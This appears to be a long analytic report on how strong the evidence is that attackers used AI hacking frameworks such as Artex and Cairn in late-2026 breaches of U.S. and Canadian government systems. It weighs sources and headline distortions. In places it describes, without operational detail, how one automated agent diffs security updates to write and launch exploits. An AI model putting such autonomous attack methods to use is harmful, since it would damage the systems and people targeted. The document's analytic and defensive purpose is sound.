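| A security company's findings | A company that has examined traces | The company chooses what to publish and often sells defences |
| Timing alone | Nobody | No known trace connects AI with the intrusion |

A company that publishes detailed traces may offer better evidence than a minister who gives one sentence. But an on-record statement commits the speaker to specific wording, and the wording matters. On 30 November the Canadian government disclosed "unauthorized activity" in its networks that it suspected was carried out with the help of AI, according to AFP's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). By the next day, the summary of AFP's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026) described a cyberattack "aided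 by artificial intelligence", without saying that this was a suspicion. New evidence may have emerged overnight, but it is at least as likely that the qualification was lost as people repeated the claim.

Firm statements can also lack important details. Bell Canada blamed its breach on an "agentic threat actor", as quoted in Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026), but the phrase does not specify which tool was used or how much the AI did. CISA has said it responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, including at federal agencies, but would not tell Greig how many agencies the attackers had breached. Its statement is good evidence that attackers have used these tools against the U.S. government, but it does not establish whether any particular department was affected.

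When evidence is missing, it is easy to infer from a breach's timing that AI was used. Greig's article on CISA's alert also lists recent breaches at several federal departments. The list is useful background, but a hurried reader could take every breach on it for an AI-assisted intrusion. A breach that came to light in the same month as the alert may have involved a stolen password and no AI.

### Who gains from exaggerating, and who from keeping quiet

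An organisation that has lost its customers' data has a reason to mention AI, because an attack using new AI tools sounds less avoidable than one through a server that nobody had updated. Often both descriptions are true, since the Cyber Centre lists unpatched software and weakly protected accounts among the common ways attackers get in, with or without AI.

Microsoft, like other security companies, has products to sell, which is a reason to read its claims closely. It published *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) on 25 November, and four days later *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) explained how one of its products could help against the same tool. But this is a poor reason to dismiss the company's claims, because it also sees more attacks than almost anyone. It also had security products to sell in March, when it reported only early experiments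 with AI agents, "not yet observed at scale". Even its November report made the fairly modest claim that hackers were using Artex to speed up their existing ways of working.

Some of the exaggeration comes from people retelling the reports. After Microsoft's October report, a headline circulated that a Chinese AI agent had "hacked 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants" (a tenant is one organisation's account with the service). Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had said the tenants were targeted, which does not mean they were all breached.

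Investigators, victims and AI companies also have reasons to say too little. Investigators who reveal how they recognised a tool give its users a chance to hide the signs, and investigators can use an open server only until its owner learns that somebody is reading it. Victims who expect lawsuits tend to say as little as they can. An AI company may not want the public to know that its model helped a hacker, although Anthropic chose to disclose this.

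Many victims may not know that AI was used. An organisation with poor logs cannot find traces of Artex in them and will probably report an ordinary breach. The Cyber Centre said in October that much AI-driven activity was still noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect, but would likely become harder to spot as the technology improved.

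## U.S. systems where AI use has been reported

Anonymous officials have linked Artex to breaches of three U.S. government systems: one that spy agencies use to study public information, a national police database, and the Agriculture Department's software for paying farmers. Google has separately reported that AI hacking tools were used against an American aerospace organisation. No agency is known to have said on the record that AI played a part in the breach of its system.

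### The spy agencies' open-source intelligence system

On 24 November the New York Times reported that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had recently discovered a breach in a system for analysing open-source intelligence. "Open-source" here refers to information that anyone can read or buy, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images, and not to published program code, as it does for Artex. The system searches this material for anything useful to intelligence analysts.

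According to the article, which The Straits Times republished, two people familiar with the matter identified the other agencies as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies maps and satellite images, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies. Nextgov reported the same day that one person had confirmed the breach and another had said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). The two newsrooms' matching accounts make the breach itself quite believable, though both may have spoken to the same people.

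The breach exposed some unclassified information, but the Times could not establish which. "Exposed" means that the intruders could have read the data; they may or may not have copied it. The two reports give no date for the break-in, so the intruders could have had access for hours or for weeks.

Much of the unclassified data in the system is public anyway, but data vendors also sell information that can be highly revealing, especially in combination with other data, as the Times pointed out. For example, one commercial data set might show where a mobile phone is each night, and another might show which phones regularly enter a military base. Neither includes names, but combining them with a public property register may identify an officer and the house where she lives. An intruder who reaches a system where analysts have already combined such data can skip most of that work.

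The analysts' searches may be more sensitive than the data. A foreign intelligence service could buy many of the same data sets, but not a list of what the CIA had searched for. A month of searches about one shipping company would reveal an interest in that company, even if the searches returned only newspaper articles. It is not public whether the system kept a record of searches or whether the intruders could see it.

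Spy agencies use open-source data alongside secret sources to form judgements, so an intruder who could change the data might mislead them. No report suggests that anyone did so, and the people who spoke to the Times described exposure, not tampering.

The evidence that the hackers used AI is weaker than the evidence that the breach occurred. Some of the people familiar with the matter told the Times that they believed the hackers had used Artex, but did not explain what the tool had done. It might have run the whole intrusion, or only found one weak server while a person did the rest. Investigators have not published any traces from the system, so outsiders cannot tell whether investigators found the labels that Artex leaves in logs or inferred its use from the pace of the attack.

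The Times quoted an unnamed ODNI official as saying there had been no disruption to critical capabilities. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026), an article from a small outlet that relies heavily on other publications, reports that ODNI confirmed the intrusion. Even by that account, ODNI did not confirm the use of AI. The CIA declined to comment, and the NGA did not respond.

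### The FBI's National Crime Information Center

Local, state and federal police use the National Crime Information Center, a nationwide FBI database, to exchange information about criminal suspects. On 20 November CNN, citing people briefed on the case, reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of the database. President Trump appeared to confirm the breach the next day, and on 22 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the FBI had "an incident".

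The FBI had made no public statement about the database by 4 December, according to YAC News, though two of the most senior people in the government have acknowledged an incident. Their remarks are good evidence that it took place. In the remarks the Times quoted, neither man mentioned AI or what the intruders reached.

No figure for stolen or exposed records has appeared, and the damage would depend heavily on whether the intruders could change records or only read them. If they could only read them, a criminal group could check whether the police were looking for its members, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same for its agents. Intruders who could change records could also delete a warrant or invent one, and an officer at a roadside stop might act on the result. Any police database carries these risks, and neither kind of misuse has been reported in this case.

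The point of entry is also unknown. Police forces across the country use the database, so an intruder might have got in with an account stolen from a small local department, without breaking into the FBI's own network. In that case it would be imprecise to say that hackers "breached the FBI", although the same records could be at risk.

The Times mentioned the FBI breach on 24 November as background to the spy agencies' case, without connecting it to any AI tool. The claim that hackers had probably used Artex followed ten days later.

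The FBI issued its warning about Artex on 13 November, a week before CNN's report. The warning listed government among the sectors that attackers had targeted with the tool since August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). No report links the warning to the FBI finding Artex in its own database, and the bureau had plenty of other reasons to issue it, including the ConnectWise campaign.

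The Independent counted two FBI breaches in recent months, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), so an article about an FBI breach could refer to either one. The claim about Artex concerns the second, which involved the police database.

### The Agriculture Department's payment applications

The Agriculture Department discovered a cybersecurity incident in the week before the Times's 24 November article, and some internal applications went offline as a result. Nextgov first reported the incident. A department employee gave the Times a similar account but did not indicate that AI was involved.

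Other accounts specify what stopped working. On 20 November, according to YAC News, the department acknowledged that its applications for paying farmers were down because of a cyber threat. The New York Post, as relayed by Inquisitr, also reported outages in the online systems the department uses to pay farmers. "Internal applications" and "farm payment applications" could well be the same thing, since staff may use the applications to process payments to farmers.

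The department is the only one of the three agencies reported to have confirmed its own case within days. However, a "cyber threat" can force an application offline without a break-in. A security team that sees somebody probing a system, or learns of a serious flaw in its software, may switch the system off before an intruder gets any further. By 4 December, press reports were calling the incident a breach. Anonymous officials support that description, but the department's confirmation, as reported by YAC News, does not fully support it.

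The outage is poor evidence of what the attackers wanted. Spies usually prefer a system to keep running, because a failure brings in investigators. If the officials are right that hackers tied to China were responsible, the department's own staff probably took the applications down to contain the intrusion. But an extortion gang might have caused the outage deliberately. No published account mentions a ransom demand or reports that the attackers took farmers' records or diverted a payment.

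Farm payment systems hold information of some value to a foreign government, probably including names, addresses and bank details. Such a target is less surprising if AI agents did much of the work, since they make it easy to try obscure systems. This makes the officials' claim plausible, but it is not evidence that Artex was there.

### What the New York Times added on 4 December

On Friday 4 December, the Times reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions "using an advanced artificial intelligence hacking tool", as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Other outlets identified the tool as Artex. The report changed the public evidence differently for each system.

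The claim about Artex and the spy agencies' system was already ten days old, but the information about who was responsible was new. In November, the Times's sources had described initial signs pointing to China. Officials were now "quite confident" that the intruders were affiliated with China, according to Inquisitr. This does not necessarily mean they were more confident about the tool, although new forensic findings could have strengthened both conclusions.

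The links between Artex and the intrusions into the FBI database and the Agriculture Department were new. Officials and cybersecurity experts said that China-linked hackers using the tool had likely carried out the FBI attack, and the claim about the Agriculture Department was similarly qualified. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) attributes both claims to "some officials and experts", which suggests that the Times did not hear them from everyone it asked.

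Written standards for U.S. intelligence analysts define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, so claims at the lower end would be wrong nearly half the time. Officials talking to a reporter may use the word more loosely. Here it applies to two claims, that the hackers had links to China and that they used Artex. An official could be almost certain of one and unsure of the other, and the published wording would be the same.

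According to YAC News, officials cited the use of Artex as one reason for suspecting China, along with other forensic details and the choice of targets. If they misidentified the tool, their case against China is weaker. If anyone identified the tool as Artex because the hackers seemed to be Chinese, the reasoning would be circular. The reports don't show that anyone did this, but it can't be ruled out without the forensic details.

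Officials also said in the article that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, Constantin reports. Officials and researchers told the Times that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese hackers. Investigators with access to the logs would know when each intrusion began, but the public knows only when the news came out. The three incidents became public between about 20 and 24 November, but the break-ins could have been weeks apart. Disclosures can cluster because agencies tend to check their own systems for the same signs once another agency has found an intruder, and because reporters look harder for breaches when breaches are in the news.

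SpyCloud, a Texas security company, shared findings with the Times from a server that the hackers appeared to be renting. Of these findings, YAC News reports only that activity on the server matched the working day in China. That may help identify the hackers, but it doesn't show whether they used AI.

The Times said it was unclear how serious any of the breaches were, and the officials did not know or would not say how far each one had gone. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not respond to the paper. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters and that CISA declined to comment. Agencies refuse to discuss open investigations whether or not press accounts are accurate, so their silence is not evidence for or against the report.

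Many readers will have seen these claims only in headlines, which dropped most of the qualifications. Political Wire's headline changed "most likely responsible" to a flat statement that China had hacked the agencies. AsiaOne's headline credits the Times but otherwise presents AI use as fact, although the Reuters story beneath it uses the words "are suspected" of the hackers in its first sentence. All such articles go back to one report, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, took this one partly from the New York Post and the Independent, and YAC News links to Inquisitr for what officials told the Times.

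The Times's two articles are not fully independent of each other either. Dustin Volz and Julian E. Barnes worked on both and may have gone back to the same officials, who could then have corrected their first impressions after more time to investigate. But the overlap also means that the reporting on AI in these three breaches depends largely on one newspaper and on sources whose number and positions readers do not know.

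The claims that Artex was used against the spy agencies' system, the FBI and the Agriculture Department are plausible. CISA said on the record on 1 December that it had responded to attacks with agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies. Artex was the best known of those frameworks and easy to get, so at least one of the recent federal breaches probably involved it. The claim about the spy agencies' system is the strongest of the three, because sources made it in November and officials were still making it in December. The claims about the FBI and the Agriculture Department are newer and rest on a single article, and investigators could still change their minds about which tool was used in those two cases.

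### The aerospace organisation in Google's report

The case Google reported is the only one of the four in which a named company claims that attackers used AI tools. The claim appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report of 16 November that Google's researchers wrote with Mandiant. According to Otto, they observed open-source frameworks, including Cairn and PentAGI, in activity against an aerospace organisation in the United States and other organisations across Asia. The press accounts do not name the American organisation or say what it makes.

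Otto lists two tools and several targets in one sentence, without saying which tool was used against which target. Cairn is the more likely tool in the American case, because Greig's later article on CISA's alert links Cairn specifically to the U.S. aerospace sector. PentAGI may have been used only in Asia, or the attackers may have used both tools. Artex is less likely, because it had drawn more attention than the other frameworks and Otto would probably have mentioned it if Google had found it there.

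It is also unclear how far the attackers got. Otto described activity "targeting" the organisation, which could include a failed attempt. Nextgov called it an "intrusion" in a headline the same day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). The headline writer might have used the word loosely, but a specialist site has some reason to be careful with it, so the attackers probably got into at least one system. Neither account establishes that they obtained administrator powers or took any designs, and the victim's work in aerospace is not evidence that they did.

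Google's report contains little that would identify the attackers. Markovic reports that both criminals after money and suspected Chinese spies have been experimenting with such tools. An aerospace organisation would interest either group, so the choice of target does not show which was responsible.

The "fully automated" attack that made the headlines is a separate case in the same report. It involved a different system, exploit_agent, whose operators left comments in Russian and seemed interested in French websites. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes an attack and launches it against sites that have not yet installed the fix. Google found it on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The claim that no human took part applies to that operation, not to the one against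 the aerospace organisation, where people may have directed much of the work.

Google's aerospace organisation may also be among the 19 or more organisations targeted in the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 had described four days earlier. Those targets included defence and semiconductor organisations, and many aerospace companies also do defence work. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) very probably describes the same campaign, and its headline places some of the targets in the United States. Google and Unit 42 could therefore have seen the same victim and labelled it differently. The aerospace organisation could equally be a separate victim, since anyone can download Cairn. Until Google or Unit 42 says more, counts of American Cairn victims should allow for the possible overlap.

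Google is well placed to recognise these tools, and its statement is firmer than a belief relayed by an anonymous official. But it sells security services, and because the victim is unnamed, outsiders cannot compare its findings with the organisation's own account. Otto explains how Google learned of exploit_agent but not how it learned of the activity in the aerospace sector. There is good evidence that attackers used an AI framework there, but only weak evidence of what they achieved with it.

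### The four cases compared

The dates in the table are those on which each case became public, because no date of entry is known for any of them.

| System | Date made public | Data exposed | Reported AI role | Level of evidence for AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence system used by the CIA, NGA and ODNI | 24 November 2026 | Some unclassified information, contents unknown; no classified material, according to people familiar with the matter | Hackers believed to have used Artex; which stages it ran is unknown | Anonymous officials and others, in November and again in December |
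| FBI National Crime Information Center | 20 November 2026 | Unknown | Hackers "likely" used Artex, a claim first reported on 4 December | Anonymous officials and experts, in one newspaper report |
| Agriculture Department farm payment applications | About 20 November 2026 | None reported; applications went offline | Hackers "likely" used Artex, a claim first reported on 4 December | Anonymous officials and experts, in one newspaper report |
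| Unnamed U.S. aerospace organisation | 16 November 2026 | Unknown; accounts differ on whether attackers got in | An open-source framework, probably Cairn | A security company's findings (Google) |

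## Other U.S. breaches in the same weeks

The best official evidence that attackers have used AI tools against American governments is a CISA alert of 1 December, which does not name the victims. CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks as of November 2026. Some of the victims were civilian agencies of the federal government. Others were governments below the federal level, including those of tribes and territories, or operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies.

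"Numerous" covers all three groups together, so most of the cases could have been at federal agencies or at county offices. Federal law also defines an "incident" broadly enough to include an imminent threat to a system, so some of these attacks may have failed. CISA gave no starting date, so the cases could go back well before the autumn.

People outside the government can't match the public cases to CISA's statement because it gives no names, but they can rule out a few. The phrase "federal civilian executive branch" excludes the Pentagon and the courts, which both appear in press lists of recent breaches. State cases are harder to place. For example, the West Virginia Legislature's cyber incident in November could be one of CISA's cases or have nothing to do with AI.

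Other governments have been more specific. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that attackers used AI against his country's Department for Work and Pensions in November (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

### Five breaches that press accounts list together

In his article on CISA's alert, Greig wrote that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had disclosed breaches "in recent weeks", along with the CIA, the FBI and the courts. Six days earlier, in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (2026), he had described much the same group of departments as battered by hackers "this year". "This year" is more accurate, because two of the breaches became public in August and September.

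Leaving aside the CIA, FBI and Agriculture cases, five remain. No known report links AI to any of them.

| Organisation | When it happened | When it became public | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's firearms bureau | Unknown | 26 August 2026 | Intruders entered a system holding information on targets of investigations |
| Pentagon personnel data centre | October 2025 to July 2026 | Late September 2026 | Exposure of personal data on about 3.05 million people |
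| Transportation Department, through a contractor | By 6 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Truckers lost telephone help with registration |
| Federal bankruptcy courts | 9 October 2026 | By 15 October 2026 | Court notices stopped nationwide |
| Treasury's financial-crimes network, FinCEN | Unknown | 24 November 2026 | Intruders entered some systems; others went offline as a precaution |

The Pentagon breach affected by far the most people. A defence official said that "a small number of unauthorized users" had access to personal data at the Defense Manpower Data Center for about nine months, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead people. ABC's headline probably counts only the living, while Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach*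 (2026) counts both groups.

The exposed records included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and job specialties. A criminal could use the first three to open a bank account in a victim's name. The job specialties would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service, which could search the list for people who maintain submarines, for example, and then find out which of them are in debt. Officials said in September that they had found no sign of misuse.

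Artex can have played almost no part in this breach because it came out in July 2026, the same month the data centre found and closed the flaw. Other AI hacking frameworks were available in 2025, so the attackers could have used one, but nobody has reported that they did. Nine months of undetected access is also quite unlike the fast, noisy intrusions that CISA and the FBI have described.

In the same week, the FBI told its staff about a breach of its recruitment site, FBIJobs.gov. A hacker had threatened to publish employees' home addresses and Social Security numbers, and the bureau was treating every employee's data as compromised, ABC News reported. This is very probably the earlier of the two FBI breaches that the Independent counted, and is separate from the one in the national police database.

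At the Justice Department, the intruders got into a computer system of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ firearms agency says hackers breached system containing investigation targets* that the system was not connected to any other at the bureau, which shut it down after discovering the breach. The isolation limited how far the intruders could go but did not protect the information about investigation targets on the system itself. A suspect who learns that the ATF is investigating him can destroy evidence or disappear.

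Qilin, a ransomware gang, claimed the attack. Such gangs lock or steal an organisation's files and demand money, often threatening to publish what they took. Qilin offered no proof, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *ATF Reports Hack on Standalone System, Says Missions Unaffected* (2026). The bureau had not disclosed whether it lost any data, DiMolfetta noted in *ATF investigating ‘major’ cyber incident after ransomware group claim* (2026). The ATF's own statement establishes the breach, but the evidence for Qilin's involvement is the gang's own claim, and extortionists have an incentive to appear dangerous.

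The attackers in the "Transportation Department breach" hit Senture, a Kentucky company that runs a call centre for the department's trucking regulator. Senture's network went down, which also cut off its phones, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack on Senture disrupts federal trucking registration phone support* (2026). Truckers could still get help through online tickets and chat, and the department said that the regulator's data was not compromised. Losing the phone line was still a nuisance, because many truckers had depended on it to get past errors in a registration system that was only a few months old.

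The bankruptcy courts kept accepting filings and holding hearings after their outage of 9 October, but they could not send notices electronically or on paper. DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident halts U.S. bankruptcy court notices nationwide* (2026) described delays in communications with creditors, the people and companies a bankrupt person or business owes. A creditor who never hears of a case may miss the deadline for claiming a share of what is left. The courts offered ways to ask for relief from deadlines.

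FinCEN, the last of the five, collects reports from banks about transactions that may involve money laundering or other crimes. It announced on 24 November that intruders had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems". A spokesperson told Greig that investigators had found no evidence that the intruders reached the database of bank reports or the one that records who really owns companies. FinCEN gave organisations that file reports until 30 December, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026).

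Of the five, FinCEN is the most likely to be among CISA's "numerous incidents". It belongs to a civilian department, the breach became public in November, and CISA is helping to investigate. But CISA also helps agencies after breaches that have nothing to do with AI, so this is only a reason to watch the case. The news came on the same day as reports of the CIA breach, but officials cited no wider attack, according to *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026). Officials may have changed their view of some cases by 4 December, when the New York Times linked several other breaches to hackers tied to China.

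### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. The outages therefore do not belong on a list of breaches, though saying there is no evidence of an attack is weaker than denying one and leaves more room for later findings.

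AI may still have contributed to the NSA's outage, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed to the urgent patching of software flaws that AI had found. The agency had resumed normal operations by 20 November, according to the news site The Record. Microsoft, which also had an outage, said that AI did not cause it.

Patching can cause an outage because an update changes software that other programs depend on. A careful organisation therefore installs each update first on a test system, then on a few working machines, and only later everywhere. Researchers are using AI to find more flaws, so there are more updates to test and install. Attackers can also use AI to turn a new update into an attack, as the operators of exploit_agent did, so each day of testing carries more risk.

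Updates can interrupt services even when there is no intruder. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one update in 500 causes an interruption. An organisation that installs 50 updates a month can expect an interruption about every ten months. At 250 updates a month, it can expect one about every two months. If hurried testing also doubles the share of updates that go wrong, it can expect one about every month.

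On 21 October, European governments took websites offline as a precaution after researchers used AI to find old, unnoticed flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Visitors could easily have assumed that hackers had taken the sites down. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes the shutdowns.

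CISA still recommends patching quickly. A bad update usually disrupts service for hours, while an intruder who gets in through an unpatched flaw can do damage for months.

### What the Reuters survey can show about AI

The same Reuters report has the best available measure of whether breaches have become more common. Reuters asked 16 cyberattack response firms, technology vendors and cyber insurers about their work in October. Most reported sharp increases, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%.

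News accounts have reported that result imprecisely. Some of the companies compared October with October 2025, while others compared it with the rest of 2026, so "more than a year earlier" is only partly right. Greig wrote on 1 December of breaches "over the last month", which could be read as November. Kobie opened her article by saying breaches had doubled, which is the top of the range, but gave the full range in the next paragraph.

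The individual figures vary more than the range suggests.

| Company | Change reported | What the company counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated |
| Wiz | Threefold | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Threefold | Cyberattacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents | 2026 average |
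| Kroll | Up 72% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Huntress | No change | Incidents | October 2025 |

Seven of these companies compared October with October 2025, and the median of their figures is Rapid7's 41%. The median is a crude summary because it gives small and large companies the same weight, but it is still a better single number than "doubled".

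Two of the three largest increases in the table, those at GuidePoint and Wiz, are in calls and requests, not breaches. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described responders facing false alarms as well as real attacks. Alarming headlines may also prompt a nervous company to ask for a check it would have skipped a year ago. When one firm turns a victim away, the victim calls another, so a single breach can produce several calls. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that on 29 October his company rejected as many victims as in the first half of the year. He gave no number, and a firm with spare capacity might have rejected only a handful by June.

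Incident counts avoid some of these problems, but one successful attack on a supplier can still create work for responders at many of its customers, as in the ConnectWise campaign that Microsoft described in October. A few such attacks in one month could raise several firms' totals, whether or not the attackers used AI.

Even so, the increase is probably real. The companies compete and work in several countries, so it's unlikely that so many of them had the same busy month by chance. AI is a reasonable explanation for part of the increase, because free hacking frameworks had been spreading since the summer. But Rapid7 described its figure as part of "a year-long climb in volume", and much of that climb happened before Artex existed.

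The size of the rise cannot show how many of the breaches involved AI. If a firm handled 100 incidents in October 2025 and 141 a year later, attackers might have used AI in none of the extra 41, if the growth had other causes, or in 100 of the 141, if people who used to work by hand had switched to the new tools. Huntress's total did not rise, even though it has found traces of Artex in intrusions at its own customers.

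Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His company saw a spike in lower-level intrusions, while the number of severe incidents held steady. That is roughly what one would expect if AI tools help people get into many poorly defended systems but are less useful for causing serious harm once inside. At Sophos, by contrast, billable hours rose 23% while the number of incidents stayed flat, so the average case took more work.

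The attackers may be short of people too. Segal described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom. The gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." It is unknown whether that gang used AI. A count of cases where responders found traces of an agentic offensive framework would be far more informative than the overall rise, but Reuters did not publish one.

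## Canadian systems that were entered

The Canadian government has said that attackers inside its networks appeared to be using AI. No U.S. agency is known to have said that about a breach of its own systems. Canada has named one system the attackers entered, NEXCOL, where the breach affected about 125,000 documents. The attack also hit the website where people apply to join the armed forces. Bell Canada, one of the country's main telephone and internet companies, was separately breached in the same weeks and blamed an "agentic threat actor".

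### What NEXCOL holds, and who would want it

Canadian companies often need a permit to sell military goods or other sensitive technology abroad, and they apply for it through NEXCOL. The system also handles arms import permits and related certificates. The foreign ministry counted 5,724 export permit applications in 2025, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026).

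Officials deciding on a permit generally need to know what the goods are, who is selling and buying them, and what the buyer will do with them. The applications therefore record in detail a trade that companies and their foreign customers tend to keep quiet. Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity at the University of Guelph, told CBC News that the files can reveal who builds Canadian military technology, what they export and where it goes, which he called "a map for spies" (Wilson, *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files*, 2026).

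If a small company in Ontario made a part for another country's military drones and neither side publicized it, a permit file would still connect the company, the part and the buyer. A foreign intelligence service that read the file could then target the company, whose network is probably easier to enter than the drone maker's.

A large set of files would be even more useful. Each permit describes one sale, but several years of permits might show that a country is stockpiling ammunition or has changed suppliers. Commercial rivals would like to see the prices, and a company trying to get around export controls could study how successful applicants described their products.

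Ordinary criminals can use the files more simply, to commit fraud. Dehghantanha warned that the files offer "very convincing" material for messages that trick people into handing over banking or credit card details. An email that mentions a real permit application, with the right date and buyer, will look genuine to the person who filed it.

### From discovery to disclosure

The government discovered the breach on 25 November, though some articles give that as the date of the breach itself. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said that her department "became aware" of the breach that day and that officials uncovered it after the government detected unauthorised activity in its networks.

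Xinhua and the Indian agency IANS both wrote that the breach "occurred" on 25 November. The IANS article, Prokerala's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026), words this almost identically to Xinhua, so the two are probably not independent, and the minister's wording is the better guide.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Several weeks before 30 November | The government detects unauthorised activity in its networks |
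| 25 November | Global Affairs Canada learns of the NEXCOL breach; the defence department takes down a web page as a precaution |
| 28 November | NEXCOL is fully back in service after a shutdown and testing |
| 30 November | The government discloses the wider activity, and Anand discloses the NEXCOL breach |
| 1 December | Anand gives the number of documents, people and organisations affected |
| 3 December | The Cyber Centre reports no other incident in which attackers compromised information |

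The government has not said when the intruders first got into NEXCOL. They could have entered on the day of the discovery, but the weeks of earlier activity make an earlier date at least as likely. The number of documents taken does not show how long they had access, because a program could copy 125,000 documents in about 35 hours at one a second, or in three and a half hours at ten a second.

Containing the breach took three days at most. The department kept NEXCOL offline while it added protective measures and tested the system, then restored all services on 28 November. The outage probably caused exporters little trouble beyond a few days' delay. Neither the shutdown nor the new measures protected any documents that the intruders had already copied.

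The public learned of the breach from two statements on 30 November, which explains some of the contradictions in the press. The first, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), concerned government networks as a whole. It described several weeks of unauthorised activity that "appears" to be the work of attackers with AI tools, but did not name NEXCOL or any other system. A Canadian Press story in the Brandon Sun that evening, *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026), noted that the government had not said which systems were affected or whether attackers had breached any data.

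Anand's statement, issued the same day, named the system but gave no figures. Markovic (2026), in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, combined the two statements. Wilson dates Ottawa's confirmation of the breach to 1 December, perhaps because Prime Minister Mark Carney and Anand both spoke that day about compromised data. Articles from early on 1 December, including ThreatRoundup's, still described the loss of data as unknown, which was correct when they were published but out of date by that evening.

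On 30 November, five days after the discovery, Anand told her officials to contact the affected users. She said they had contacted everyone by the next day. Some of those five days may have gone into working out whose documents the intruders had reached.

### How much the intruders took

The breach affected about 4,600 individuals and organisations and about 125,000 documents. *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026) reported both figures, which came from Anand, on 1 December. Its headline uses "more than", but its first sentence uses "roughly", which is accurate. The department qualified both figures with "at this point" in the statement that IANS quoted, so they could change.

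That averages about 27 documents per person or organisation, though a large defence manufacturer probably accounts for far more, and someone who once applied to export a single item for far fewer.

The 125,000 documents could well cover several years. There were 5,724 export applications in 2025. If each came with ten documents, a number chosen only for illustration, 125,000 would be a little over two years' worth at that rate, and with five documents each it would be more than four years' worth. The estimate is crude because NEXCOL also handles import permits and certificates. The government has not published the number of documents in the whole system, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intruders reached most of it or a small part.

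The intruders almost certainly copied some data, but it is uncertain whether they copied all 125,000 documents. David McGuinty, the defence minister, said that data had been stolen, according to the Associated Press story that ran as SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) and as ABC 10 News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). Anand, who gave the 125,000 figure, said the documents were "affected", which could mean that the intruders copied them or only that they were able to open them. Carney's phrase, "some data compromise", is just as vague.

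A day later, McGuinty said that "no important document" had been lost, as Bronskill reported in *Il est difficile d'attribuer un mobile à la cyberattaque du fédéral* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the Cyber Centre's statement on 3 December that the NEXCOL case was a "serious breach". McGuinty may have meant that the intruders got no secret defence documents, which could be true, but an exporter whose customer list was taken might consider that file important.

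The claim that the stolen files held military and commercial information comes from one anonymous source familiar with the investigation, who spoke to CBC News, according to *Canada confirms cyberattack compromised 125,000 government documents* (Sarabia, 2026). Wilson's article also relies on CBC News for this claim, so it does not add a second source. The claim is plausible because companies enter this kind of information into an export permit system.

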